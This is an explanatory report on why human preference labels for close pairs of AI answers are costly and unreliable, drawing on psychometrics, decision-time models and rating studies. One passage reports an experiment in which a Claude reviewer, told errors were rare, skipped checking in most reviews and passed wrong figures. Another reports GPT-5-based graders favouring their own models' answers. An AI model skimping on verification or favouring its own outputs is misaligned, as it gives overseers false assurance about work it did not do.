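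One answer to a request for advice may be short and accurate, and another longer and more helpful but with a small mistake. If raters split evenly between them, the Bradley–Terry model estimates a quality gap of zero, just as it would if raters split evenly between two answers of nearly identical quality.

A study of sound recordings gives some idea of how often people can tell things apart without agreeing on which is better. Jepsen and Jensen (2026), in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, tested 92 volunteers on four programs that remove background noise from speech, along with the clean originals. In one part, listeners heard three clips, two of them identical, and had to pick the odd one out. They were right in 70% of trials, against 33% by chance. If they guessed whenever they couldn't hear a difference, they heard one in about 55% of trials.

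In another part, the listeners heard two clips and could choose either one or "no preference". They stated a preference in 68% of trials. Some of those preferences may therefore have been based on differences they could not reliably hear, although finding the odd clip among three is harder than comparing two.

The results for two of the programs, MeanFlowSE and StoRM, resemble the advice example. Listeners told their output apart more often than chance and stated a preference about half the time, but Jepsen and Jensen found no clear preference for either program overall. The votes may have cancelled out because listeners had different tastes, each program did better on different recordings, or some listeners were guessing.

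A developer could separate near ties from pairs on which raters have firm but opposing preferences by showing the same pair to the same rater again, after enough time for the rater to forget it. On a near tie, the rater's choice will often change, but a rater who firmly prefers brevity or detail will choose the same answer both times. Vote shares from a single round can't show this difference. Sun and colleagues assume that each rater is perfectly consistent and that all the randomness comes from differences between raters, while Thurstone's basic case assumes one observer whose judgments fluctuate. Both assumptions produce the same kind of S-shaped curve.

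Another test is to improve one of the answers slightly. If both answers have a spread of 1, improving one by one unit raises its share of the vote from 50% to 76%. If raters weigh the answers' strengths so differently that the spread is 5, the same improvement raises the share only to 56%. A third sign is a circle of preferences, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. According to Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, this usually happens because a different aspect decides each comparison. No single quality score can represent such a circle.

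A developer that buys more labels for a near tie will eventually identify the better answer. If the two answers excel in different ways, the extra labels only measure how many people have each taste, and the result may change with the next group of raters. Thurstone's method required the researcher to specify first what the observer should judge. Asking which answer is more accurate, rather than which is better, may give a pair a clear winner, but the developer then has to decide how much accuracy should count against brevity or detail.

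### Whether improvements are harder to see in strong answers

If Weber's law applied to text, a fixed improvement might be harder to notice in a strong answer than in a weak one. Labeling costs would then rise even if the gap between answers stopped shrinking. At small gaps, the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the raters' sensitivity, so if raters became half as sensitive, the developer would need four times as many labels.

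But the law's prediction depends on what people count. Suppose raters notice only differences of 8% or more. If they count useful points, they will notice an increase from 10 to 11 but not from 20 to 21, so improvements will be harder to see in strong answers. If they count mistakes, they will notice a drop from 2 to 1 but not from 20 to 19, so improvements will be easier to see in strong answers.

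People's sensitivity to differences does not have to fall as a scale goes up. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (Reda, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) discusses how people judge correlation in scatterplots, charts that show data as a cloud of points. People tell two correlations apart more easily when both are high and the points lie close to a line. This result is about correlation, not quality.

Elo ratings and reward scores cannot show whether raters become less sensitive to improvements as text answers get stronger, because the scores are calculated from raters' choices. The scales are defined so that a gap of 1.1 in log-odds units means raters pick the higher-scored answer 75% of the time, whether the answers are weak or strong. If raters did become less sensitive, the scores of strong answers would move closer together, just as they would if the answers were more alike.

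A direct test needs a measure of improvement that doesn't depend on raters' preferences. Researchers could take weak and strong answers to the same prompts, add one factual error of the same kind to each, and ask the same raters to compare every altered answer with its original. The study by Jepsen and Jensen doesn't use this kind of design, since each pair of programs processed a different set of recordings. Even for sound, a standard measure may be a poor substitute for listeners. Differences between clips' scores on PESQ, a widely used automatic measure of speech quality, had almost no correlation (0.05) with how often listeners could tell the clips apart.

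For chatbot answers, the closest evidence is that Bai and colleagues' reward models were less accurate on pairs of high-scoring answers. Their figures do not show how far a loss of sensitivity, rather than other possible causes, explains the drop.

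## Why comparing strong answers takes longer

How well a rater tells two answers apart also depends on how long the rater spends reading both, checking whatever seems doubtful, and deciding between them. Longer and more technical answers take longer to read and check, regardless of the quality gap. A smaller gap makes deciding slower, in a way that psychologists can describe exactly.

### Deciding as gathering evidence

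The drift-diffusion model is the standard account of how long a choice takes. In this model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) traces its stopping rule to Abraham Wald's work on statistical tests in the 1940s. Psychologists began using it in about 1960, at first for simple judgments about sights and sounds.

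A rater starts with no evidence either way. At each moment the evidence moves a little toward the better answer, and it also wanders at random, because the rater notices strengths and weaknesses in no particular order. After time t, the evidence is

W(t) = v·t + B(t)

Here v is the drift, the average speed at which evidence for the better answer arrives, and it is proportional to the quality gap. B(t) is Brownian motion, a random movement whose variance grows by one in each unit of time. If the evidence reaches +a, the rater picks the better answer, and if it reaches −a, the rater picks the worse one. The distance a measures the rater's caution. The chance of picking the better answer is

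p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with Δ = 2av, so the gap a developer measures depends on the raters as well as the answers. If raters become twice as cautious, the measured gap for the same pair doubles.

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, give a simple route to the average time. Count a choice of the better answer as +1 and a choice of the worse one as −1. The average choice divided by the average time is then v/a. The average choice is also 2p − 1, which equals tanh(av), the hyperbolic tangent. So

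mean time = (a/v) · tanh(av)

The table shows this for a rater with a = 1, with time in arbitrary units. The last column shows how long the rater would need in order to be right 95% of the time.

| Drift (v) | Quality gap (Δ) at a = 1 | Chance of picking the better answer | Mean time at a = 1 | Mean time for 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 5.3 |
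| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 132 |

With a fixed boundary, the time levels off as the gap shrinks, while accuracy keeps falling. When the gap narrows from 1 to 0.2, the rater's accuracy drops from 73% to 55%, but the rater spends only 8% longer. Even with no gap, noise carries the evidence to a boundary after a² units of time on average, which is 1 in this example.

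To stay equally accurate as the drift v falls, a rater has to move the boundary a outward so that a times v stays the same. The mean time then grows as 1/v², so halving the quality gap quadruples it. The number of votes needed for a reliable majority follows the same rule. Shrinking the gap from 1 to 0.2 multiplies the time in the last column by 25 and the number of labels needed for a 95% reliable verdict by about the same factor, from 11 to about 270. The developer can make up for a small gap with longer thought or more raters.

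The accuracy of Bai and colleagues' reward models fell from 74% to 67%. If raters with a fixed boundary had become less accurate by the same amount, they would have taken about 5% longer to decide. Raters who kept their accuracy at 74% would have taken 2.2 times as long. So the decision model predicts a large rise in deciding time only if raters become more careful as the answers get closer.

### What happens near indifference

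People take longer over closer choices. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) call this the chronometric function, the counterpart of the psychometric curve, which describes accuracy. The pattern holds even when people say which of two numbers is larger. It also holds for choices without a correct answer, such as picking a favourite colour, choosing between gambles, or choosing between a smaller payment now and a larger one later.

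The drift-diffusion model can predict individual choices quite well. Echenique and colleagues fitted it to 100 choices from each person in an experiment where people chose between payments at different dates, then used it to predict 40 of each person's other choices. On average it got 6% of those choices wrong, and 95% of the observed response times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean.

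People take longer over close choices, which is odd from an economist's point of view because picking the wrong option matters least when the options are nearly equal. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues credit Ian Krajbich and his co-authors with pointing this out in 2014. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prefer the explanation that people have to discover how much they value each option, and that it takes longer to discover that two values are close than to recognise a clear favourite.

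A person could limit the waste by giving up sooner on choices that look close, and Fudenberg and colleagues showed when this is the best policy. Someone who knows how much better one option is, but not which one, should use a constant boundary, requiring the same amount of evidence however long the choice takes. Someone who doesn't know the size of the difference learns about it while thinking. If the evidence is still near zero after a long time, the difference is probably small, so more thought is worth less. That person should settle for less and less evidence, with the boundary eventually shrinking toward zero in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time spent thinking.

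Slow choices are as accurate as fast ones if the boundary is constant, but less accurate if it shrinks. Many experiments find that slow choices are less accurate. In one study of food choices that Fudenberg and colleagues reanalysed, people were quicker on average when they picked the usual favourite than when they picked the other item. The simple model also predicts longer times on close choices than people take.

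If raters of chatbot answers behave in the same way, they will spend somewhat longer on a near tie than on an easy pair, but not long enough to be as accurate. Much of the added difficulty will show up as unreliable labels, so a developer who looks only at minutes per label will underestimate it. Slower labels will also tend to reflect weaker preferences. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a signal of preference strength for this reason, while acknowledging that the relationship is complex.

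People can judge less accurately when options are harder to understand, even if the difference between them stays the same. In Witzig (2024), *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, 300 people chose between taking a payment and giving one to somebody else. One group saw each payment as a sum that they had to add up. Their choices responded less to changes in the amounts, although the stakes were the same. They were also less sensitive when they only had to say which of two numbers was larger. Long or technical answers may have a similar effect on raters, who have to understand each answer before they can compare the two. In the drift-diffusion model, this would mean a lower drift rate, so raters would take longer or make more mistakes.

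### How long raters take to read two answers

The simple model covers only the time in which evidence accumulates. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), which applies the drift-diffusion model to raters with different tastes, mentions an extended version that adds "non-decision time", the time people need to process the options. Processing takes a fraction of a second for two colours but can take minutes for two long answers.

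Reading time also explains why a comparison is not always quicker than a score. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people rated image captions, spending about ten seconds on each caption, and also made comparisons. The comparisons were not significantly faster, which the paper attributes to their requiring about twice as much reading.

If a rater reads four words a second and 100 tokens are about 75 words, reading both answers in a comparison would have taken about 60 seconds when Meta's average answer was 159 tokens long and 97 seconds when it had grown to 259. These times don't include any checking.

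The measured times vary enormously with the material.

| What raters compared | Average time per comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Video clips of one or two seconds | 3 to 5 seconds | Christiano and colleagues |
| Answers to everyday instructions | about 180 seconds | Lyu and colleagues |
| Long answers to hard questions about a document | 419 seconds | CH-Wang and colleagues |
| Professional work products | over an hour | Patwardhan and colleagues |

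The three-minute figure comes from Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, who measured it while building a test of how well models follow instructions. They hired 16 raters who had passed a qualification test on easy pairs, and paid them $16 an hour. At three minutes each, a label cost 80 cents, more than a hundred times the estimated 0.7 cents for a pair of video clips in 2017. Labeling times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 79 seconds.

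CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed raters as they compared pairs of long answers from a single model to deliberately challenging questions. Raters took an average of 419 seconds just to choose between two answers, with outliers removed to reduce the effect of breaks and distractions.

CH-Wang and colleagues also timed a more demanding version of the task, in which raters marked the passages they liked or disliked, about ten in each pair, and ticked boxes to give their reasons. This took 455 seconds, 9% longer than simply choosing an answer. They suggest that the increase was small because a plain choice already requires raters to read both answers carefully and reason about their preferences. If so, raters spent most of the seven minutes understanding the answers.

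These averages don't show that better models alone slow raters down. The long answers came from a small model with eight billion parameters, while HREF compared 32 models, some with more than 100 billion parameters, against a fixed model with 405 billion. Raters still took more than twice as long over the small model's answers as over those in HREF, probably because the questions were harder and the answers longer. Early comparisons weren't always quick either. Crowdworkers who compared chatbot answers for *PRD* (2023) needed 6 to 10 minutes per task, though one task may have included several pairs.

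Comparisons probably take longer as models improve because the requests get harder. Developers learn little from asking a strong model to do simple arithmetic, so they give it harder work, as Meta did when it asked raters to write more complex prompts. The answers to harder requests take longer to read and check.

The idea that raters take longer to compare language-model answers of similar quality is still an inference from other kinds of choice. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether raters take longer over close pairs than over easy pairs of the same length. Researchers could test this with a dataset that has several timed labels per pair, by comparing the times on pairs that split the raters evenly with the times on pairs where the raters all agreed, after adjusting for length.

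The effect could be hard to find. With a fixed boundary, deciding would take 8% longer on a near tie than at a gap of 1, as in the table. If raters spent 30 of HREF's 180 seconds deciding, the difference would be 2.4 seconds, against a standard deviation of 79 seconds. A study would need about 17,000 labels of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and Lyu and colleagues collected about 7,000 in total. A study would need fewer labels if it adjusted for length or if raters took more care on close pairs.

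### When one comparison takes an hour

The longest comparisons come from professional work. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI recruited professionals averaging 14 years of experience to write tasks from their own jobs, such as producing legal documents, engineering designs and financial analyses. Most tasks came with reference files. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's, with neither labeled.

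Comparisons took over an hour on average. An expert's first review of a task took an average of 109 minutes, according to monitoring software. The experts who wrote the tasks estimated that doing one from scratch would take 404 minutes, so a first review took about 27% of that time. At that rate, four independent reviews would take 436 minutes, longer than doing the task.

Ranking models takes many comparisons, so the cost adds up quickly. OpenAI sampled each model three times on each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade every sample, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Patwardhan and colleagues put the cost of a 109-minute review at $86, or about $47 an hour. At that rate, if every comparison took an hour, grading one model would cost about $94,000. They used the median wage for each occupation, which they think understates what such experienced people charge.

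Even after working that long, experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, counting a tie against a clear preference as half an agreement. OpenAI also asked other experts to judge how serious GPT-5's failures were on tasks where its work had lost to the human's. In 23% of their ratings, these experts said the model's work was better than the human's.

Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a human professional's. This is what we should expect if agreement falls as the quality gap between model and person shrinks. The comparison gets harder as a model approaches the human standard, but may get easier again if the model pulls well ahead. The strongest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, about the point where the choice is hardest. Models have improved much since then, so comparisons on the same tasks may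 now be easier or harder, depending on how far the newer models have pulled ahead.

OpenAI built an automated grader on GPT-5 to reduce the cost of expert grading. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. But it agreed with them less often on the work of OpenAI's most capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that models often favour their own answers. So the grader saves the most time on comparisons that people already find easier. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts as the main method.

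### The limit that review puts on speed

The 109 minutes of review also limit how much time a strong model can save. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), by an independent researcher, considers an expert who asks a model to do a GDPval task, reviews the result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough. Even if the model worked instantly and never failed, the expert would still spend 109 minutes on review, compared with 404 minutes to do the task without a model, so the work could go at most about 3.7 times as fast. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, which lowers the limit to 3.56. If the expert redid every piece of work that failed to beat the human's, the work would go only 1.12 times as fast.

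The upper limit doesn't depend on model quality, so better answers can't raise it unless they are also quicker to review. This matters for preference labels because the rater only reviews. When a model produces both answers in minutes, the rater's review takes up nearly all the time needed to produce the label.

The limit assumes that experts review everything and always need 109 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues expect professionals to get faster as they become used to a task, and a reviewer who trusted the model could skip some checks. Whether experts will spend more or less time on better answers depends on how they check.

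A rater can check an answer by looking for a reason to reject it. Suppose an answer makes 20 factual claims, and the rater checks them in order and stops at the first false one. If one claim in five is false, the rater checks about five claims on average. If one in twenty is false, the average is about 13, and if one in a hundred is false, it is about 18. Better answers take longer to check this way because the rater usually finds a false claim later, if at all.

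In Lijo's model of checking, by contrast, reviewers should spend less time on a draft as errors become rarer. The reviewer decides in advance how long to check by weighing the time spent against the consequences of missing an error. In his example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, ten minutes to repair it, and ten hours to deal with one they miss. The reviewer should then spend about 12 minutes on a draft with a 10% chance of containing an error, and less than one minute if the chance is 1%. Each tenfold fall in the error rate shortens the recommended check by the same number of minutes, and below about 0.85% in this example, checking isn't worth the time.

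Raters who compare answers may follow either pattern. A rater who wants to know which of two fluent answers is more accurate has to search harder as errors become rare, because the errors distinguish the answers. A rater who cares mainly about finishing will check less. Raters also have less reason to check than Lijo's reviewer, because a wrong label hurts the developer, not them.

A short labelling time does not show that a comparison was easy, because the reviewer may have checked very little. Lijo tested how trust affected an AI reviewer, a version of Claude, that checked short financial briefs containing nine figures. When he told it that 3% of the drafts contained an error, although 30% did, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. When he told it the true rate, it always checked something and let no wrong figures through. The experiment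 did not test people, but Lijo also cites a study of consultants who used GPT-4 on a task chosen to be too hard for it. Those who also received an overview of prompting took 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time, while consultants without the model took 38 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time.

### Practice and pay

Practice makes raters faster without necessarily making them careless. They learn what the instructions mean, where errors tend to be and which parts of an answer they can skim. Some of this speed is a real gain in efficiency, but it could hide a rise in difficulty. If a team's average time per comparison stays at three minutes while its raters gain experience, the pairs of answers may still be getting harder to compare.

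Paying raters a fixed amount per pair can also shorten comparisons and make them less accurate, because raters earn more by deciding sooner. Developers sometimes add a time limit as well. In *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025), two raters were paid per pair and had two minutes per response to consider relevance, coherence, completeness, conciseness and instruction following. The limit was meant to imitate users who judge quickly, but it also keeps raters from spending much longer on answers that are close.

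People's slower choices are usually less accurate, but Fudenberg and colleagues note that this pattern reverses when experimenters reward speed, perhaps because the pressure makes people stop at arbitrary moments.

In the drift-diffusion model, a rater in a hurry has a closer boundary. In the next table, the drift stays at 0.5, so the answers are the same, and only the rater's caution changes.

| Rater's caution (a) | Chance of picking the better answer | Deciding time per label | Labels for a 95% reliable majority | Total deciding time |
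|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hurried) | 0.62 | 0.24 | about 45 | about 11 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 11 | about 10 |
| 2 (careful) | 0.88 | 3.05 | 3 | about 9 |

A hurried rater decides almost four times as fast as an ordinary one, but the developer needs about four times as many labels, so the total deciding time hardly changes. The total reading time rises, however, because each additional rater has to read both answers. The hurried group reads the pair 45 times, compared with three times for the careful group. The longer the answers, the more a developer saves by paying raters to think longer after reading them.

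The comparison assumes that a rater's errors are random and average out with more thought, but some are not random. A rater who prefers long answers or lacks the relevant knowledge will make the same mistake after an hour as after a minute, and only a different rater can correct it. Developers therefore still need more than one rater for important pairs, even when the raters are careful.

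## How often people agree on near ties

Most published agreement rates, like the 71% among GDPval's experts, are averages over a whole dataset, so they don't show how often people agree on the closest pairs. A few studies break agreement down by how close or how good the answers were.

### The same person, three days later

One way to measure reliability is to ask the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examines whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. In it, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, but it could draw on the person's stored memories for only one. Participants marked one answer as "much better" or "slightly better", or called the two "about the same".

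Ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. Where they had first said "much better", they preferred the same answer in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%). Where they had said "slightly better", they did so in 17 of 29 (58.6%). Switching to "about the same" counted as a change, so guessing would match the first choice a little under 50% of the time.

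If each person has a fixed chance of picking their usual favourite, and the two sessions are independent, the results imply that this chance is about 85% after a "much better" rating and 71% after "slightly better". The same results would appear if some people always repeated their choice and the rest guessed. In that case, about 48% of the "much better" ratings and 17% of the "slightly better" ones reflected a firm preference. Two answers per person aren't enough to tell which account is right.

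The evidence is weak. If the strength of the first rating made no difference, a gap this large between the two groups would still appear by chance about one time in six, even before accounting for all the judgments coming from only ten people. The pairs were also unusual because, from each person's 100 questions, a language model had selected the 15 whose answers differed most in ways that came from the memories. The answers therefore differed visibly even when people found them about equally good.

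Still, the result led the team to drop the "slightly better" judgments. Its reward model used only the 291 judgments marked "much better" out of the 821 that passed quality checks, so the team collected nearly three acceptable labels for each one it used.

### Predicting one rater from the others

If strong preferences are more reliable, the strength of some raters' preferences should help predict another rater's choice. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested this in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* on HelpSteer3, Nvidia's public set of comparisons in which raters also score the strength of their preference from 1 to 3. They set aside each rater's choice in turn, keeping only cases where all the other raters preferred the same answer. They then averaged the strength of the other raters' preferences and checked whether the set-aside choice was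 the same answer.

| Average strength of the other raters' preferences | Choices predicted | Missing rater chose the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Raters disagreed more often when the others had only a weak preference, and the same pattern appeared in a larger part of the dataset. But these agreement rates are much higher than people usually reach on chatbot answers, partly because Khorasani and colleagues counted only cases where the other raters were unanimous. They warn that the 100% figures do not mean universal agreement.

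The dataset is probably another reason. The counts match a set of 2,467 pairs with three raters each, in which 2,349 pairs were unanimous and 118 split two to one. Three raters who all guess will agree a quarter of the time, so if every split came from a near tie on which all three guessed, near ties would make up only about 6% of the set.

That seems too few, and Nvidia may have removed many of the others before releasing the data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia left high-disagreement pairs out of the original release of HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset. A similar filter on HelpSteer3 could also explain the perfect scores, because it would remove any pair on which two raters strongly preferred one answer and the third preferred the other. Khorasani and colleagues' result therefore supports the idea that the strength of a preference carries information,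 but tells us little about how often people agree on near ties.

### Agreement on good answers and bad ones

People may also agree less about strong answers than about weak ones. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) tested this indirectly in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* while building a Korean dataset. They wrote 90 requests about subjects such as Korean history, food and social issues, and collected answers from 31 models. Two of 15 native speakers scored each answer from 1 to 5, using a scoring guide and a sample answer worth 5 points.

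The two raters gave identical scores 52.2% of the time, differed by one point 30.7% of the time, and by two or more points 17.1% of the time. They agreed most often on answers that deserved the lowest score, and agreement fell steadily as the deserved score rose. Son and colleagues conclude that people can usually recognise a poor answer but often differ over which answers are very good.

This suggests that raters would also struggle to choose between two very good answers. But the study's raters scored one answer at a time, and people may disagree about whether an answer deserves a 4 or a 5 while still agreeing on which of two answers is better. Many of the models were also small and may have produced a lot of poor answers, in which case two raters would have agreed on low scores more often by chance.

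When Son and colleagues later turned the scores into pairs, they left out answers whose two scores differed by two or more points, then matched answers scoring above 3 with answers scoring 2 or less. The resulting 818 pairs included no near ties. These pairs make sense for testing whether automated judges can pick the better answer, but a judge could do well on them and still fail on the pairs that strong models produce.

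### Twenty-five raters for each pair

Three raters can't reliably separate a near tie from an easy pair, because when all three guess, they still agree unanimously a quarter of the time. With 25 raters, guessing would produce a split of 18 to 7 or wider only about 4% of the time. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people judge each pair of answers. They used 50 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, such as a request for a metaphor about time, with ten pairs of answers per request, for a total of 12,500 choices.

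The raters often disagreed. On some pairs, their votes spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other.

Many answers were also alike in content. Jiang and colleagues had each of 25 models answer 100 requests 50 times each and measured how similar the answers were, on a scale where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2. For 79% of requests, a model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, for example, models mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. Answers with similar content can still differ in quality, but these results suggest that mixing answers from several models may preserve less of the difference in quality on open-ended requests than a developer would hope.

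Jiang and colleagues tested how closely scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four language models acting as judges matched the average human rating. The scores matched less closely when raters considered the answers similar in quality, and when raters disagreed with one another. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because developers mostly train such systems on pairs with a clearer difference.

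Some of the drop would occur even with a very good automated judge. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, and scores vary little when the answers are similar in quality. The human average is also less reliable on these pairs. At a quality gap of 0.2, a majority of 25 independent raters would pick the better answer only about 69% of the time, so a judge that always picked the better answer would still disagree with the majority on nearly a third of such pairs.

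Whatever the cause, an automated judge is hardest for a developer to validate on near ties, where human labels also cost the most.

### Why people disagree

People might disagree because they apply a shared standard with some noise, because their tastes differ, or because they have no preference until the question makes them form one. The reason affects whether more labels are worth buying. Extra labels can settle a near tie when people share a standard, but they can't settle a difference of taste. If people form their preferences only when asked, extra labels mostly measure the question's influence more precisely.

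Zhang and colleagues argue that taste explains most disagreements. They examined MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs with four raters each) and the full set of labels from HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each). They counted a pair as divided if raters preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. The count leaves out pairs where every preference was slight, which probably include many near ties.

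In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, raters had significant preferences for opposite answers. This is hard to explain if the raters could barely see a difference.

To find out why raters disagreed, three team members read 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
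| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

One person asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Another told the model to pretend to be a database server, and one answer described the server while the other imitated it. In both cases, reasonable people could prefer either answer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

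However, their method can't establish that the raters had stable preferences. They inferred the causes by reading the answers, without asking the raters, and agreed only moderately about those causes. Two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader who looks for a difference in style will usually find one, even if the raters were guessing. No one judged the same pair twice in these datasets, so it isn't clear whether raters would have repeated their choices.

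A standard reward model also treats pairs that divide raters much like pairs they agree on. Zhang and colleagues trained one on majority votes from MultiPref. When raters had agreed, the model gave the answer it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning, and the average was about the same when they were divided. Even when most raters had called the pair a tie, the average was 66%.

### Preferences that people form on the spot

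Some raters may have no real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine labels. They draw on work by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart, as if they had never held an opinion. They also draw on later work by the psychologist Paul Slovic and others, who found that people often construct a preference from whatever comes to mind when they are asked for one, so changing the wording or order of the options can change the choice.

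Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both effects in two datasets where people gave scores out of 100. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot answers, they found 683 pairs of very similar items in which the same person had rated both. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these pairs. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues think the first person had no preference to report, while the second found the answer balanced one time and evasive the other.

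In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests differed only in wording, the same person's scores were more than 30 points apart in 17% of cases. One person scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

Collecting more ratings may not average out this instability. In PluriHarms, people who scored more consistently also rated requests as more harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The link between consistency and higher scores may come partly from the scale, since someone who scores almost every request near 100 has little room to vary and will look consistent.

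Findings from these ratings may not apply to preference pairs. A person can use a 100-point scale differently from one day to the next and still choose the same answer from a pair. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than rating them, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their argument may therefore apply best to near ties, where neither answer is clearly better. They could not test such pairs, and they point out that most widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items needed to do so.

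### How to tell the explanations apart

A developer could test the three explanations by varying how and when it asks people to compare outputs. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a near tie.

| Test | Noise around a shared standard | Settled taste | Preference formed on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person judges the same pair again | The choice often changes | The choice stays the same | The choice may change if the person notices something different |
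| The developer swaps the order or rewords the question | Choices do not shift in any particular direction | Choices stay the same | Choices follow the order or wording |
| The same person judges other pairs that differ in the same way | Small errors on one pair do not predict choices on the next | Someone who prefers brevity keeps choosing the shorter answer | Choices vary with what each request brings to mind |

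A developer probably learns most about near ties by showing people the same pair again, as with answers that excel in different ways. The developer can then compare how often people agree with their own earlier choices and how often they agree with one another.

This test wouldn't need many people. Suppose 20 raters split evenly on a pair. If they were all guessing, about 10 would repeat their choice in a second session. If they all had firm tastes and answered at random only 10% of the time, about 18 would repeat it. The developer should swap the order of the answers in the second session, since a rater who always picks the answer on the left would otherwise seem to have a firm taste.

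No published study seems to have made both measurements on the same set of near ties. The closest evidence is that people repeated only 58.6% of their "slightly better" choices after three days, which suggests many of these choices were unstable. But the strong, opposite preferences that Zhang and colleagues found are harder to explain without differences in taste. Both explanations could easily be true, with unstable choices more common when people feel only a slight preference.

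These tests would still miss disagreements about what the question means. Someone who thinks "helpful" means informative and someone who thinks it means emotionally supportive may each answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the developer would have to ask them how they understood the question, or analyse how different groups use the word. Rewriting the instructions might then improve agreement more than buying more labels would.

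### What lawyers could tell apart

A group of raters may be able to detect a real difference in quality even if its members often disagree. For *JudgmentBench*, researchers at Stanford and the companies Snorkel AI and Harvey had 51 practising lawyers judge answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a reply to an opponent's arguments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. The researchers varied the quality by telling the model to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six points, including precision and depth of analysis. They chose this method because it made the levels hard to tell apart.

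In 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers chose the answer with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, less than the 75% that defines a just noticeable difference. Combining their choices gave much more accurate results. Each pair of levels within a task received about 17 judgments, and if these were independent, a majority would be right about 93% of the time. Ranking the three levels by the combined comparisons gave an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.150 when lawyers scored single answers against a list of criteria. Comparisons also did better than scoring at separating neighbouring levels, such as "excellent" and "good".

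This is what we would expect if the lawyers shared a standard and applied it with some noise. But the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so they might have shared a preference for longer answers. They didn't always pick the longer answer, or they would have been right far more often.

To check, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent answer in each pair and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent answer by about as many words as it had been shorter.

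| Comparison | Excellent answer chosen, original lengths | Excellent answer chosen, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate (180 pairs) | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good (120 pairs) | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All 300 pairs | 70.3% | 43.7% |

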